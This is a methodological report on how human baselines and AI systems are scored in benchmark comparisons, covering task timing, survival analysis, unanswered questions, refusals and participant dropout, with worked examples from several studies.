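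The way METR measured time may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people often spent between 25% and 75% of a 5- to 15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. One ten-minute task might therefore involve eight minutes of work and another only three. Nobody has tested whether removing this overhead would make human time a better guide.

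Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that the source of the human times can change a conclusion. Some earlier analyses had concluded that an AI system's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao showed that METR's success curves can't establish this, and tested it using repeated runs of the same tasks. With all the tasks, and under several assumptions that the data can't verify, Zhao ruled out a constant or falling risk for nine of ten leading models. Zhao couldn't rule it out for any of the ten when using only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Having fewer tasks may partly explain this change, since it makes the results less certain.

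### Ten people and 30 minutes

Researchers can handle people who don't finish by dropping failures or by using survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed to study the time until an event, such as death or recovery, when some patients leave the study first. Survival analysis can give a misleading accuracy score if the researcher treats wrong answers as missing information.

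In a hypothetical study, ten people each have 30 minutes to answer the same hard question. Four answer correctly, after 8, 12, 18 and 25 minutes. Two answer incorrectly, after 10 and 20 minutes, and one quits after 15. The other three reach the limit without answering, which is called a time-out.

The four successful times average (8 + 12 + 18 + 25) / 4 = 15.75 minutes, and their geometric mean is 14.4 minutes. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long the question takes people, because only 40% of them answered it correctly within half an hour.

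The ten people worked for 198 minutes in total: 63 on correct answers, 30 on wrong answers, 15 on attempts they abandoned and 90 on attempts that ran out of time. Dividing that total by the four correct answers, as Holmes and Schmitt do for AI systems, gives 49.5 minutes per correct answer, more than three times the average time for a successful attempt.

The best-known method in survival analysis is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Here the event is a correct answer, and the method tracks the share of people who have not yet given one. Each time someone answers correctly, the researcher multiplies that share by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of people still working just before that answer. When someone leaves for any other reason, the share stays the same, but n falls by one.

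| Minute | What happens | People working just before | Kaplan–Meier estimate of share correct (%) | Actual share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Correct answer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | Wrong answer | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | Correct answer | 8 | 21 | 20 |
| 15 | One person quits | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| 18 | Correct answer | 6 | 34 | 30 |
| 20 | Wrong answer | 5 | 34 | 30 |
| 25 | Correct answer | 4 | 51 | 40 |
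| 30 | Three time-outs | 3 | 51 | 40 |

After 30 minutes, the estimated share of people without a correct answer is 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 49%, so an estimated 51% answer correctly within that time. A system that answers the question correctly in 45% of its runs would be 5 points ahead of people if the human score is 40%, but 6 points behind if it is 51%.

The estimate is too high because the method assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stayed. This can be reasonable in a medical study when a patient moves to another city, since the patient may still recover after the researchers lose contact. But the person who gave a wrong answer after ten minutes has finished and will not go on to give a correct one.

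The method nevertheless divides that person's share among the eight people still working, so each of them counts as 11.25% of the group instead of 10%. It does the same after another person quits and after the second wrong answer. By minute 25, one correct answer adds 16 percentage points.

The right figure for accuracy is the cumulative share correct, which is the number of people who have answered correctly by a given time divided by everyone who started. At 30 minutes it is 4/10 = 40%. Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence, and treat a wrong answer as a competing event, meaning one that rules out the event of interest. The person who quit and the three who timed out also remain in the denominator, because they had the chance to answer and didn't. (The next section considers other ways to score a time-out.)

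The person who quit could be an exception. If they left at minute 15 because of a fire alarm, their departure had nothing to do with the question, and it is reasonable to treat it as lost contact. Treating only that person this way, while counting the wrong answers as final, gives 43%. If they left because they were stuck, the figure should stay at 40%.

The Kaplan–Meier method is more useful for estimating how long a task would take if people kept going. In the example, the estimated median time is 25 minutes, compared with an average of 15.75 minutes for the people who succeeded. METR's January note says that its task lengths would increase if it used survival analysis in this way, treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours. Even the 25-minute estimate may be too low if the people who left were further from a solution than those who stayed.

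### What to record

Researchers can choose between these calculations only if they have kept the necessary data. They should record active time (time spent working on the question) as well as total elapsed time. Project Euler's clock, for example, starts when the site publishes a problem, so someone who starts a day late and solves it in an hour appears to have taken 25 hours. METR avoided a smaller version of this problem on its shortest tasks by starting the timer after people had read the general instructions.

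Active time is hard to measure exactly. A person who stops typing for five minutes may be making tea or thinking about the question. A pause button and a record of when people switch to another window can help, but the researcher should keep the original times so that others can check any correction.

Researchers should also record when each attempt ended and whether it ended in a correct answer, a wrong answer, a decision to quit, a time-out or a technical fault. A short question to people who quit would distinguish those who were stuck from those who had to leave for unrelated reasons. METR described some of its baseliners' reasons for giving up as unclear, which is one reason it is hard to know how to treat their attempts.

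Finally, researchers should plot human accuracy at several time limits so that readers can find the gap at the limit that matters to them. In the ten-person example, human accuracy is 10% at 10 minutes, 30% at 20 minutes and 40% at 30 minutes. A system with 25% accuracy would lead by 15 points at 10 minutes, but trail by 5 points at 20 minutes and by 15 points at 30 minutes.

A curve taken from one 30-minute session is only an approximation, because people pace themselves. Someone who knows they have ten minutes may skip a check or guess earlier than they would with 30. To measure the effect of a limit properly, researchers should randomly assign people to different limits. A cheaper method is to ask everyone for their best answer so far at 10, 20 and 30 minutes, although the interruptions may slow them down.

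## Completion versus correctness

Someone who runs out of time hasn't given a wrong answer, but hasn't given a right one either. Researchers can count the question against that person, give partial credit for it or leave it out, and the choice can reverse the accuracy gap. AI systems also leave questions unanswered, so researchers face the same choice when they score a system. (People who leave the whole study are a separate problem.)

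Suppose a researcher assigns N questions, receives A answers and finds that C of them are correct. The completion rate is A/N, accuracy when answered is C/A, and overall accuracy is C/N. Because A cancels,

C/N = (A/N) × (C/A),

or in words, overall accuracy = completion rate × accuracy when answered.

The completion rate measures how often an answer arrives in time. Accuracy when answered helps someone who already has an answer decide whether to trust it. Someone about to ask a question needs overall accuracy, which is the chance of getting a correct answer.

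In the invented test from the start of this report, people averaged 79 correct answers out of 100 and the system got 84. Suppose people had answered only 85 of the questions, while the system answered all of them. Their accuracy on the questions they answered would be 79/85 = 93%, 9 points above the system's. Their overall accuracy would still be 79%, 5 points below the system's.

### K-BrowseComp's human trial

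These measures differ most on hard questions, where people often find no answer. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp with 400 web search questions. One asks for the title of the 13th poem in a poet's tenth collection, and the solver must first identify the poet from question 29 of a 2018 practice exam.

For the human baseline, the researchers drew 60 questions at random and divided them among four native Korean speakers. Each question went to one person, who had a single attempt of up to 30 minutes and could use search engines but no AI assistants. The researchers then looked up GPT-5.5's existing answers to the same 60 questions. GPT-5.5 could make at most ten searches per question, and a reply of "I don't know" counted as no answer.

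| | People | GPT-5.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9 | 26 | |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 24 | |
| No answer | 44 | 10 | |
| Completion rate | 27% | 83% | +57 |
| Accuracy when answered | 56% | 52% | −4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15% | 43% | +28 |

People were slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the questions each answered, but GPT-5.5 had much higher overall accuracy, entirely because it answered about three times as many questions. If people had matched its completion rate and stayed as accurate, they would have scored 47% overall.

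Comparing people's 56% with GPT-5.5's 43% gives people a 13-point lead, but the comparison is unfair because the two figures are calculated differently. The figure for people leaves out the 44 questions they couldn't finish, while the figure for GPT-5.5 counts as failures all ten questions it didn't answer.

The 56% is also a poor estimate of how people would do on all 60 questions. People searched for the full half hour on each of the 44 questions they left unanswered. Applying the 56% to the full set assumes they would have got about 25 of those right if they had answered them all. More time would probably have produced some correct answers, but the unanswered questions were probably harder than the 16 that people answered.

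The 60 questions came equally from the benchmark's two parts, one written by human contributors and the other by an AI system. GPT-5.5's lead over people was much larger on the human-written questions, where it solved 15 of 30 and people solved 1, a gap of 47 percentage points. On the 30 AI-written questions, GPT-5.5 solved 11 and people solved 8, a gap of 10 percentage points.

Filtering is a likely reason for the smaller gap. The researchers kept an AI-written question only if two smaller models failed it, and they counted a refusal to answer as a failure. This made the AI-written questions harder for models but not necessarily for people. The full benchmark has 300 human-written questions and 100 AI-written ones. Weighting the two results in that proportion puts people at 9% and GPT-5.5 at 47%, which widens the gap from 28 points to about 38.

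### Comparing the same questions

One fair comparison scores both people and GPT-5.5 on every assigned question. In this trial, people answered 15% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 43% correctly. This comparison suits a claim about who is more likely to find the answer under the trial's limits.

The other fair comparison uses only the 16 questions that people answered. People got 9 of them right, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many GPT-5.5 got right. Its totals are compatible with any number from 0 to 16. It would lead by 19 percentage points with 12 right answers and trail by 19 with 6.

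Comparing accuracy on answered questions, 56% for people and 52% for GPT-5.5, is fairer than comparing 56% with 43%, but the two figures still cover different questions. People's accuracy is based on the 16 questions they could finish in half an hour, while GPT-5.5's is based on 50, probably including many that were too hard for people to finish. The human sample is also so small that one more correct answer among the 16 would have raised people's accuracy from 56% to 63%.

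As with the filtered benchmarks discussed earlier, choosing the 16 questions based on one side's results would bias the comparison, here probably in people's favour. The comparison would be good evidence about questions that people can finish in half an hour, but not about the rest.

Worst-case bounds show how much missing answers could change a result. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, reports these bounds alongside its results for the answered questions. In the Korean trial, people's overall accuracy would be 15% if all 44 missing answers were wrong and 88% if all were right. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives 43% to 60%. These ranges overlap, so the trial can't show who would have done better if both had answered every question. The upper end of the human range is very unlikely, though, since people got only about half of their submitted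 answers right.

### Scoring a blank

Researchers who include unanswered questions must decide how many points each one gets. In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, people get 54 right and 6 wrong, and run out of time on the other 40. An AI system answers all 100 and gets 60 right. The table shows their scores under four scoring rules.

| Rule | People | System | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
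| A blank scores zero | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| A blank scores ¼ point, the chance level | 64 | 60 | −4 |
| A wrong answer loses ⅓ point | 52 | 46.7 | −5.3 |
| Leave out blanks | 90 | 60 | −30 |

Scoring a blank as zero is the simplest rule and gives overall accuracy. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) used this rule. People saw a sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and then had five seconds to answer a question about it, with late answers marked incorrect. This suits a study of how easily people understand sentences as they read them, but some of the errors may come from people who understood the sentence and were slow to respond. A language model normally faces no such deadline, so the rule can lower only the human score.

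The zero rule also rewards guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, programming and school mathematics, give no credit for declining to answer. A model trained to score well on such tests learns to answer every question, even when it can only guess. People who haven't been told how the test is scored may leave blanks. In the invented test, guessing on all 40 unfinished questions would have added about 10 points to their score.

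The chance-level rule adds those 10 points without anyone having to guess. This correction is reasonable when the system answered every question and people weren't told to guess. It is better to tell people in advance that a blank scores zero and to ask for their best guesses shortly before the time limit. The researcher then has real answers, which may be more accurate than chance if people have already ruled out an option or two.

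The third rule, a penalty for wrong answers, comes from school exams. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes the usual version, in which a wrong answer on a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1) points. With four options, a blind guess gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time, for an average of ¼ − (¾ × ⅓) = 0, the same as leaving the question blank.

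This penalty and the chance-level rule look different but always put the same side ahead. If C answers are correct, W are wrong and B of the N questions are blank, the chance-level score is C + B/n and the penalized score is C − W/(n − 1). Substituting W = N − C − B gives

penalized score = (n × chance-level score − N) / (n − 1).

The gap under the penalty is therefore n/(n − 1) times the gap under the chance-level rule. In the invented test, a gap of −4 becomes −5.3. Switching rules after the test can't change the winner, but telling people about a penalty beforehand may change how they answer.

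*Check The Scoreboard* tested 31 models with several scoring rules and found that penalizing wrong answers changed their ranking very little. GPT-5 models rarely declined to answer, while the older Command-R+ often did. The paper notes that in education such penalties can have drawbacks such as test anxiety, which could make some people leave blanks even when they probably know the answer. If so, applying the same penalty to people and systems would lower people's scores for a reason unrelated to what they know.

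For written answers, the chance of a lucky guess is close to zero, so the penalty has to reflect how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 80% when k = 4.

In the Korean trial, people would score 9 − 7k and GPT-5.5 would score 26 − 24k. With no penalty GPT-5.5 leads by 17 questions. At k = 1 the two sides tie at 2 points each, and at any higher penalty people lead. So GPT-5.5 did better unless a wrong answer costs more than a correct one gains. (Neither side knew of any such penalty. With a high one, GPT-5.5 might have declined more questions, and people might have withheld some of their seven wrong answers.)

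### *Jeopardy!* and Watson

The American quiz show *Jeopardy!* uses this penalty. A correct answer to an ordinary question adds the question's dollar value to the player's winnings, and a wrong answer subtracts it. Three players race to press a button, and only the fastest may answer, so a good player has to know which questions not to answer.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how IBM researchers compared their question answering system, Watson, with *Jeopardy!* champions. They measured the share of questions answered, which corresponds to the completion rate, and "precision", which is the accuracy on those questions. Watson estimated its confidence in each answer and responded only when its confidence was above a threshold. Raising the threshold gave fewer but more accurate answers, so Watson's results formed a curve of precision against the share of questions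 answered.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of the curve with two hypothetical systems that both get 40% right when they answer every question. The first system's confidence scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so its accuracy rises to 80% if it answers only the half of the questions with the highest scores. The second system's scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its accuracy stays at 40% however few questions it answers. Accuracy on the full set doesn't reveal this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on the systems' answers.

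To measure human performance, the researchers analysed nearly 2,000 past games. The table compares the winners of those games, Ken Jennings over his record 74 wins, and Watson in 2010. The last column is the product of the other two.

| | Share answered (%) | Accuracy when answered (%) | Correct, as a share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical winner | 40–50 | 85–95 | about 41 |
| Ken Jennings | 62 | 92 | 57 |
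| Watson | 70 | about 85 | about 60 |

Watson's lead of about 3 points over Jennings in the last column doesn't measure a difference in accuracy, because Jennings could answer a question only if he beat two opponents to the button. Some of the 38% he didn't answer went to faster players, and he may have known many of those answers. Watson took its test alone and could attempt any question. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the human figures only to show roughly how good Watson needed to be.

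Comparing accuracy at the same share of questions answered would avoid part of the problem. If Watson had answered only 62% of the questions, as Jennings did, it would have dropped the 8% about which it was least confident. Its accuracy would have risen to about 96% if all of those answers were wrong, and stayed at 85% if they were as accurate as the rest. Jennings's 92% lies between the two, so these figures don't show who was more accurate at that share. The comparison also can't correct for the questions that opponents answered before he could.

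Watson went on to beat two champions in a televised *Jeopardy!* match. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls headlines around the world about a computer that was better than human experts at answering a broad range of questions. But the 2010 article had already warned that one or two games are too few to measure accuracy, and that winnings also depend on speed, luck and the size of bets.

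If people rate their confidence in every answer, including guesses, researchers can plot their accuracy against the share of questions answered and compare them with an AI system at any share. In the Korean trial, GPT-5.5's 16 most confident answers would be a better match for people's 16 answers than all 50 of its answers. This would compare how well each side chooses which questions to answer, whereas scoring both on the same 16 questions would compare how well they answer them.

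### When a time-out counts as an answer

Some researchers record a time-out as a particular answer. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, asked 63 students to judge whether AI systems' answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some students saw the system's reasoning with key facts highlighted in colour, and the others saw it without highlights. Each student had two minutes per question. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect", reasoning that failing to verify an answer suggests low confidence in it.

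Counting a time-out as a rejection may fairly describe a cautious user, who would reject an answer they couldn't check. But it scores the time-out as a correct judgment whenever the system was wrong and as an incorrect one whenever the system was right. Suppose a student is given 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to judge, runs out of time on 10 of each, and judges 80% of the others correctly.

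| | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy when answered | 80% | 80% |
| Time-outs score zero | 64% | 64% |
| Time-outs count as "incorrect" | 64% | 84% |

Under the last rule, a student who is equally good at both tasks appears to be 20 points better at catching mistakes than at recognizing correct answers. A student who timed out on every question would score 100% at catching mistakes and 50% overall, the same as guessing. The overall score would be 50% only because half of the answers were wrong. If the system had been right 90% of the time, the same student would score 10% overall.

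In the study, students with highlights correctly judged 84.5% of the system's correct answers and 54.8% of its wrong ones. Students without highlights correctly judged 78.8% and 72.2%. The researchers concluded that highlights make people more likely to believe an answer, whether or not it is correct. But students without highlights were also slower, averaging 62 seconds per question compared with 47, so they may have run out of time more often. Extra time-outs would produce the same pattern, because the researchers counted each one as disbelief.

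The description of the student study doesn't include the number of time-outs, but the number needed to explain the difference between the groups can be calculated. Suppose highlights had no effect on students' judgment, nobody who saw them ran out of time, and time-outs in the other group were equally common for correct and wrong answers. If 6.7% of the other group's attempts were time-outs, its accuracy on correct answers would fall from 84.5% to 78.8%, which would explain the whole difference on those answers. The same rate would raise its accuracy on wrong answers only from 54.8% to 57.9%. Reaching the group's actual 72.2% would take time-outs on 38% of wrong answers.

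The time-out rule could explain the apparent benefit of highlights on correct answers, but probably not most of the harm on wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues could have tested this by reporting time-outs as a third outcome and recalculating the results with time-outs scored as errors. The total score can hide this problem in any study where people judge answers as right or wrong, so researchers should check the results for right and wrong answers separately.

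### When systems don't answer

A system may fail to give a usable answer because it refuses, produces output the scorer can't read, or reaches a limit on output length or number of searches. A safety filter may also block its answer, or the network connection may fail. If a person who runs out of time on a question scores zero, these failures should normally score zero too. Otherwise the system has an advantage, because it is scored only on the questions it answered while people are scored on all of them.

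*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) shows how much missing outputs can matter. The study tested 17 models on questions about language and literature, gave partial credit, and scored missing outputs as zero. In one part of the study, each model received 2,131 reworded versions of 222 questions, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning produced no readable answer to 757 of the reworded questions, or 35.5%. A related model, Ministral 3 14B Instruct, had no such failures.

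| Questions scored | Reasoning (%) | Instruct (%) | Reasoning minus Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 222, with failures as zero | 19.3 | 27.9 | −8.6 |
| 199 with at least one readable answer from Reasoning | 29.8 | 28.3 | +1.5 |

The identity works here almost exactly, although these are partial-credit scores. The Reasoning model completed 64.5% of its attempts and averaged 29.8% when it answered, and the product is 19.2%. (The small difference from 19.3% arises because the researchers gave every question equal weight, however many of its versions failed.)

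Foster and colleagues scored both models on the same 199 questions, which is the fair way to leave out failures. The 23 questions they dropped were slightly harder for the Instruct model, which must have averaged about 24% on them. Dropping harder questions therefore explains little of the Reasoning model's 10.5-point rise, most of which came from no longer counting failures as zero.

The 19.3% score is the better guide to the Reasoning model's usefulness, because someone who ran it with the same settings would have received no answer about a third of the time. The 29.8% score is a better estimate of how well the model analyses language when it returns an answer, but it is weak evidence that the model is better than its sibling. In another part of the study, where people graded answers to the original questions, the Reasoning model left no blanks and still scored 29.7%, against 34.9% for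 its sibling.

The researchers used different settings for the Reasoning model in the two parts, so the failures may have been due more to the settings than to the model. Repeating the failed part with the original settings could have tested this.

Researchers disagree about how to treat technical failures. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, scores every refusal, unreadable answer and software error as wrong. Every model is therefore scored on the same 12,484 questions and cannot raise its score by declining the hard ones. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) also marks unreadable answers as wrong on its ordinary multiple-choice questions, but excludes runs that never finished. If a system answers 760 of 1,000 questions correctly and 50 runs fail to finish, its accuracy is 76% under the first rule and 80% under the second. Lee and colleagues did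 not score a Korean model that often failed to use the search tool properly.

A reasonable test is whether a user would have experienced the same failure. If the researcher's own network goes down, the run isn't evidence about the system, and the researcher should repeat it, just as they would let a person restart after a computer crash. A refusal or a blocked answer, however, is part of what the user gets. In LALA, safety filters caused 47 missing outputs from Claude Fable 5. Counting those as zero is right for a claim about the product, but they are poor evidence of how well the model understands literature.

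A refusal can also contain text, which makes it easy to mistake for an answer. One LALA question rewrites Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot and asks how the rewrite changes its meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. A researcher who treats only blank outputs as missing would include this reply when calculating the model's accuracy on answered questions. It's better to classify replies from both models and people by whether they attempt the question, so that a person who types "no idea" is also counted as not answering.

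Refusals also tend to cluster on particular questions. In *JudgeSense*, one model declined a quarter of the requests to judge whether a text was relevant, while another declined none. Rewording a request could also change whether a model answered. Accuracy when answered can therefore change with the mix of answered questions, even if the model is no better or worse at any of them.

Restricting the comparison to questions that everyone answered solves this problem, but a model then loses credit for a good answer whenever any other model left that question blank. When Foster and colleagues kept only questions on which all 17 models had returned text, the main set shrank from 222 questions to 187. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 72.3% to 73.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 64.4% to 63.4%. Comparisons among people can lose many more questions. If ten people each answer 80% of the questions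 and their blanks are independent, all ten will have answered only about 11% of them (0.8¹⁰).

Researchers should therefore publish the number of correct, wrong and missing answers for each side, with the reasons for the missing ones. Readers can use those counts to calculate all three measures and apply any penalty. To compare the two sides on the same questions, they also need each side's result on every question. In the Korean trial, a list of 60 rows would show how GPT-5.5 did on the 16 questions that people answered.

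## Participants who drop out

Someone who leaves one question blank usually goes on to the next, so the researcher can still see how that person did on the rest of the test. A dropout leaves before attempting all the assigned questions. Every later answer is missing, and nobody knows how many of them would have been right. (People who finish but whose answers the researcher removes are a separate matter, covered in the next section.)

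Dropout rates vary widely. *Just the Facts* (2026), in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI system, lost under 3% of its participants. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used voice conversations, lost 21% of the people who passed its first attention check (186 of 870). In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges finished only 76 of the 315 text comparison sessions they started. These studies are not question answering baselines, but baselines that recruit online face the same problem.

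The dropout rate also depends on where the count starts. Another 209 people accepted the voice study but left before the first attention check. Including them raises the rate for that study from 21% to 37%.

### When missing answers bias the score

Dropout doesn't bias a baseline if it is unrelated to how well people would have done. In one of the two experiments in *Just the Facts*, eight of the 26 dropouts left after getting no message from the AI system because of a technical fault. Such a fault is about as likely to affect strong participants as weak ones. Losing these participants makes the baseline less certain, but no more likely to be too high than too low.

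When people drop out because they are doing poorly, the human baseline rises. Suppose 100 people start a test, and half would get 90% right while the other half would get 50%. The average would be 70% if everyone finished. If 20 of the weaker people leave, the remaining 80 average (50 × 90 + 30 × 50) / 80 = 75%. A system that scores 73% would then be 2 points behind the human baseline, even though it is 3 points ahead of the full group's average.

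The error equals the share of people who leave multiplied by the difference in accuracy between those who stay and those who leave. Here it is 20% × (75 − 50) = 5 points. If only 3% had left, the same difference would have produced an error of less than one point.

A puzzle that many people abandon looks easier than it is if the success rate excludes those who quit. If three of ten people solve a puzzle, four fail and three close the browser, the success rate is 43% among those who stayed but 30% among everyone who saw it. People seem to give up sooner when they are doing badly. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which tested members of the public on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one lasted 8.1 minutes.

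The bias can also go the other way. Joe and Leif (2020), in *Data Replicada #6*, repeated an experiment that asked some people to describe three times they were short of something and others to describe three things they had done the previous week. Many more people left the first group. After reading the answers, the researchers concluded that careful people had probably left because they couldn't think of three honest examples, while careless people typed anything and stayed. Careless writers made up 23% of those who remained in the first group and 11% in the second, and they did worse on a later task, judging the quality of computer monitors from their prices.

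The original experimenters replied that their own data showed no such difference between the groups, and that careless people might also struggle to invent an example. Still, a study that requires a written explanation for every answer could lose its best participants this way and produce a baseline that is too low.

### False results from dropout

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found dropout rates of 30% to 50% in standard psychology experiments run online, and showed that dropout could produce absurd results. In one experiment, they asked some people to write about eyeliner and others about aftershave. The eyeliner group then appeared to weigh about 23 pounds less than the aftershave group, according to Nathan Collins in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*.

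Random assignment should have given the eyeliner and aftershave groups about the same share of women. But many people quit when they saw the topic, and women made up 43% of those who stayed in the eyeliner group and 30% in the aftershave group. Women weigh less on average, so the difference in weight between the groups came from who had quit.

Another experiment gave a more believable false result. Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their views on gun control, asked half of them to explain those views in writing, and then asked both groups for their views again. Of the people asked to explain, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody in the other group did. As a result, explaining seemed to make people more supportive of gun control.

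Dropout could also distort a comparison of people who answer questions with and without a search tool. If the tool is tedious to use and weaker participants give up on it, the tool will seem to raise accuracy even if it helps nobody. Equal dropout rates don't rule this out, because the two groups can lose different kinds of people. With a single human baseline, there is no second group whose dropout rate could reveal the problem. The AI system normally attempts every question, so any error in the human score changes the accuracy gap by the same amount.

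### H-ARC

*H-ARC* (2024) reports its dropouts more openly than most studies. It measured how well people solve the 800 public puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which are split equally into a training set and a harder evaluation set. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that transforms the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

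The researchers recruited 1,729 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and offered them $10 each plus a possible $1 bonus. After a practice puzzle and a short quiz, most people received five random puzzles from one of the two sets. They had three tries at each puzzle and learned after every try whether it was correct. The experiment took 23 minutes on average for the training set and 29 for the evaluation set.

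| | Training set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 783 | 946 |
| Participants who didn't finish | 90 (11%) | 242 (26%) |
| Share of assigned puzzles missing | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy if every missing puzzle counts as failed | 73.3% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy if every missing puzzle counts as solved | 77.2% | 68.9% |

Many of the people who left had done some puzzles first, so the share of missing puzzles is smaller than the share of people who left. On the evaluation set, 242 people left about 629 puzzles undone, an average of 2.6 out of five each. The averages in the table include the puzzles these people completed.

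Most of the people who left gave no reason. The dropout rate was more than twice as high on the harder evaluation set, which suggests that some people left because they were struggling. The evaluation puzzles also took longer, so some may have left because they were bored or short of time. But 241 people in the training group had been assigned ten puzzles instead of five, which should have increased dropout in that group. The average of 64.2% is therefore probably slightly higher than it would have been if everyone had finished.

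Dropout affects some of the study's other figures differently. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 (98.8%) were solved by at least one person. Dropout can't have inflated this figure, because more attempts could only have added solved puzzles. The study also found that 34% of people solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, but this is easier for someone who solves one puzzle and leaves than for someone who does all five.

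### Bounds for the missing answers

To get the last two rows of the table, the researchers simulated the missing answers. For each person who had completed fewer than five puzzles, they drew enough extra puzzles at random to make five and counted the extra ones as failed. They ran this simulation 1,000 times and averaged the results, then repeated the whole process counting the extra puzzles as solved.

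A short formula for worst-case bounds, like those calculated earlier for the Korean trial, gives nearly the same answer for the evaluation set. Let m be the share of assigned questions with missing answers, and a the accuracy on the answers that people did submit. Correct answers then make up a(1 − m) of all assigned questions, and the missing answers could add anything from nothing to m. Accuracy for the full set must therefore lie between

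a(1 − m) and a(1 − m) + m.

For the evaluation set, a is 0.642 and m is 0.133. The lower bound is 0.642 × 0.867 = 55.7%, and the upper bound is 55.7% + 13.3% = 69.0%. The simulations gave 55.9% and 68.9%.

For the training set, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.762 × 0.925 = 70.5% and an upper bound of 78.0%. This range is 7.5 points wide, while the published range, 73.3% to 77.2%, is 3.9 points wide. The ten-puzzle assignments probably explain the difference. The simulation never filled in more than five puzzles per person, but the 7.5% missing rate appears to be based on all ten. If someone assigned ten puzzles left after two, eight are missing, but the simulation fills in only three. It fills in none for someone who left after six.

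The published range matches the formula if m is about 3.8%, so the simulation seems to have filled in roughly half of the missing puzzles. The wider range is safer for a claim about all the puzzles people were assigned.

The bounds are always m apart, however accurate people were. With 13.3% of the answers missing, the range is wide, and *H-ARC* calls both ends somewhat unrealistic. The lower bound would require people who ran out of time to fail every remaining puzzle, and the upper bound would require people who were struggling to solve them all.

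Researchers can also use the bounds to work out what would reverse the gap. Suppose a system solves 60% of the evaluation puzzles in three tries, which puts it 4.2 points behind the human average. It would be ahead only if people would have solved fewer than (60 − 55.7) / 13.3 = 32% of the missing puzzles. That is half their success rate on the puzzles they completed, so a reversal is possible but would require a large difference between the two rates.

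Sometimes the direction of the gap is the same at both ends. The better of the two AI systems in the paper, which was built on GPT-4o, solved 42% of the evaluation puzzles within two tries. People solved 60.2% within two tries, with bounds of 52.4% and 65.4%. The gap was therefore between −10 and −23 points, and people were ahead whatever the dropouts would have done. (That system is long out of date.)

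### Ways to handle dropouts

The choice of method can reverse the gap in the invented study of 100 people. Suppose the 20 weak participants who leave each stop after five of their ten questions, so 100 of the 1,000 answers are missing. The table compares the resulting human scores with a system's score of 73%.

| Method | People (%) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 70 | +3 |
| Count everyone assigned, with missing answers as wrong | 65 | +8 |
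| Count every submitted answer | 72.2 | +0.8 |
| Count finishers only | 75 | −2 |
| Replace people who leave | 75 | −2 |
| Weight by the probability of staying | 70 | +3 |
| Report bounds | 65 to 75 | −2 to +8 |

Counting everyone assigned closely resembles what medical statistics calls an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they switched or stopped treatment. Counting only finishers closely resembles a per-protocol analysis, which includes only the patients who followed the plan. *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) explains both analyses with a trial of two kinds of breathing support for 1,766 patients, 117 of whom switched from one kind to the other.

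Trial statisticians generally prefer intention-to-treat analysis, which counts patients in the group they were assigned to, because patients often switch treatments when they are getting worse. Excluding those who switch leaves a healthier group and makes the treatment look better than it is. Similarly, excluding people who leave a hard test can make the human baseline too high.

The analogy with clinical trials is imperfect because a patient who stops taking a drug can still have a known outcome. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, says researchers can avoid bias from dropout by collecting outcomes from everyone, including people who didn't follow the plan. A researcher running a baseline can't find out how a person would have answered a question they never saw. Counting that question as wrong is a guess that usually understates the person's accuracy.

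Ferreira and Tanni point out that the two analyses measure different things, which is also true of baselines. Counting everyone assigned gives overall accuracy, which suits a company that plans to send questions to online workers, some of whom will leave. Counting only finishers shows how accurate people are if they complete the test, which may be closer to what an employer wants to know about staff who can't leave partway through. Neither measures how accurate the original group would have been if everyone had stayed.

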